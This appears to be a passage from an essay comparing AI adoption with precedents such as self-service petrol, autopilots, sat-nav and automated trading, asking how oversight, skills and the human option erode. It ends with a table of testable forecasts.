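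The last difference is that AI can do the checking that people stop doing, which could change the forecast in either direction. Suppose a task has a 1% chance of an error that costs $100. A two-minute check costs $0.60 and saves $1.00 on average, so a sensible person makes it. If an AI checker that costs almost nothing catches 60% of errors, the chance of an error falls to 0.4%. A human check then saves only $0.40, less than it costs, so a sensible person stops checking.

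The effect of an AI checker on oversight depends on how much people were checking before. If nobody was checking, the AI checker cuts the rate of undetected errors from 1% to 0.4%. If someone was catching every error, the rate rises from zero to 0.4%. The person delegating is still 20 cents better off per task, but nobody reads the work any more.

The errors that remain may also be the worst ones to miss. A model that checks its own work could easily misunderstand an instruction the same way twice and miss the error. The software company that He and colleagues studied saw no obvious fall in quality as AI took over more of the reviewing, but that isn't enough to establish what happens with rare mistakes.

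### Speed

Self-service petrol went from about 1% of American stations in 1969 to 80% in 1992. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT went from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to more than 800 million in October 2025 (Willison 2025, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*). CTV News reported that OpenAI passed a billion active users less than four years after launching ChatGPT, and Sacra puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion by autumn 2026.

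This comparison makes AI look more exceptional than it is. ChatGPT's users grew 12-fold in about three years, but the share of petrol stations with self-service grew 8-fold in its first three years, from 1% to 8.2%. Most successful technologies grow quickly at first. Self-service then took another 20 years to get from 8% to 80% of stations, partly because stations had to convert their pumps. ChatGPT's growth has slowed as well, from 8-fold in about two years to 1.5-fold over the next year or so.

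The figures also measure different things. One counts stations that offered self-service, and the other counts people who use ChatGPT each week, including those who only ask for a recipe. That second figure is 1.2 billion, or about one person in seven. The number who have delegated important decisions to it must be far smaller, but nobody publishes a comparable figure.

Still, software can spread without anyone rebuilding a forecourt, which leaves less time to notice a loss and reverse it. Suppose people start to object when machines handle 38% of a service, and the staffed option becomes very hard to restore at 80%. American petrol stations took 15 years to go from 38% to 80%, from 1977 to 1992. Rhode Island's self-checkout limits will take effect nearly four years after an early version of the bill appeared in 2023. A law that took that long would have applied to petrol stations about 11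 years before they reached 80%, but it would come nearly a year too late if AI covered the same range in three years.

A response can be much faster if the procedure already exists, as it did for the English ticket offices, which were reprieved in under four months. When a technology moves fast, having such a procedure early matters more than knowing exactly what it will be used for.

A study that follows doctors or programmers for five years gives the best evidence on lost skills, but by the time it ends, they will be using quite different AI.

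A fast loss of staff may be easier to notice and cheaper to reverse than a slow one. When a service loses its staff in three years, most of them are still of working age and remember how to do the job, whereas after 25 years many have retired. Customers are also more likely to object to a sudden change than to one that removes a till every few years. Reversing the loss would still depend on acting before the former staff settle into other work.

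### Other precedents

Some other technologies resemble AI more closely than a shop does, at least in one respect.

Autopilots are a better guide than self-service to how people will supervise AI. Pilots watch a system that nearly always works and must take over when it doesn't, often with no warning. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the aircraft, and it crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Self-checkout customers never have to take over like that. But flying is very safe overall, and airlines regularly train and test their pilots. To supervise AI as safely, users would need similar training, which most of them will never get.

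Satellite navigation is closer to everyday use of AI. Drivers choose it freely, it makes a judgement for them, and many of them get less practice at finding their own way. It also affects people who don't use it. When an app sends thousands of drivers down the same quiet street to save each of them two minutes, the residents get the traffic. This is the same pattern as with the 21 actors, though the problem is small enough that a town council can usually fix it with a few road signs.

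Automated trading shows what happens when machines mainly deal with other machines. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, too fast for anyone to study the situation and respond. A trading firm couldn't protect itself by going back to human traders, because faster rivals would have beaten it. Exchanges responded with automatic pauses for individual shares. This is a hopeful example, because people kept some control by setting limits in advance, without watching every trade. But AI agents that work across thousands of companies have no equivalent of an exchange, which can stop trading in its own market.

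Basker and colleagues mention a precedent that is the opposite of self-service. Prepared food and grocery delivery take over work that households used to do, as textile mills took over weaving. This may be the closest match to AI in who does the work. Most people can no longer weave, and hardly anyone thinks of this as a loss of control, which suggests that losing a skill isn't always a problem. But people can judge a shirt without knowing how to weave one, while judging a diagnosis requires knowing how to make one.

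None of these precedents covers the whole sequence from free choice to a collective loss of control. Shops are most useful for predicting what happens to the staffed option, autopilots for supervision, and automated trading for competition between machines. Forecasting each step from the cases that resemble it makes more sense than looking for one technology that resembles AI.

### Predictions that could fail

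The comparison is useful only if it could be proved wrong. The forecasts below apply to services and jobs where AI comes to do most of the work, and a few years of records would be enough to test them.

| Sign | Forecast | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Price and waiting time of the human option | They rise as AI use grows, and soonest at small sites with fixed staff | They stay level for several years while AI use keeps growing |
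| Share of actions approved unread | It rises with experience, even where the error rate hasn't fallen | It rises only where errors have become rarer or cheaper |
| Number of people who can still do the task | It falls, mostly because fewer newcomers learn | People trained with AI do as well without it as earlier trainees did, and there are as many of them |
| Cost of switching back | It grows each year, for firms more than for individuals | Firms can restore human work as quickly and cheaply as before |

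The price of human service and the wait for it are the easiest to measure. Researchers could ring the same companies every month, ask for a person and record how long they wait. They would need to compare companies that use AI heavily with similar ones that don't, because rising wages could make human service more expensive even without AI. Spain's three-minute rule offers another comparison. If waits grow in neighbouring countries but not in Spain, the law is probably working. The forecast is weaker for telephone support than for bank branches, because a phone team can shrink one person at a time.

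The share of actions that people approve without reading takes more care to measure. The time they take to approve is better evidence than a high approval rate, since a careful reader would also approve good work. At 250 words a minute, a 500-word summary takes two minutes to read, so someone who approves it after five seconds hasn't read it. Researchers would also have to track how often errors occur and how much harm they do, to tell whether people are being complacent or sensibly saving time.

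An employer would have to test people without AI every year to find out who can still do the task, and keep the scores of those who started before AI arrived. The number who pass matters as well as the share. If 900 of 1,000 translators pass one year and 380 of 400 pass ten years later, the pass rate has risen from 90% to 95%, but the number who pass has fallen by more than half.

The difficulty of switching back is the hardest factor to observe, because firms rarely try it. Hospitals and banks could run a drill in which one department works without AI for a day, and record how much it gets done. Companies that rehire people also provide evidence. Klarna and Ford could still find workers with the right experience in 2025 and 2026. Switching back will have become harder if firms that change their minds in 2030 need much longer to fill the same jobs, or have to pay far more relative to other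 wages.

The signs could also show which precedent fits best. If human service becomes slow and expensive while people keep their skills, petrol stations are the better guide. If human service stays cheap but the people who supervise AI can no longer do the work themselves, autopilots are the better guide. In that case, laws that keep a cashier or a telephone line available would not address the loss of skill.
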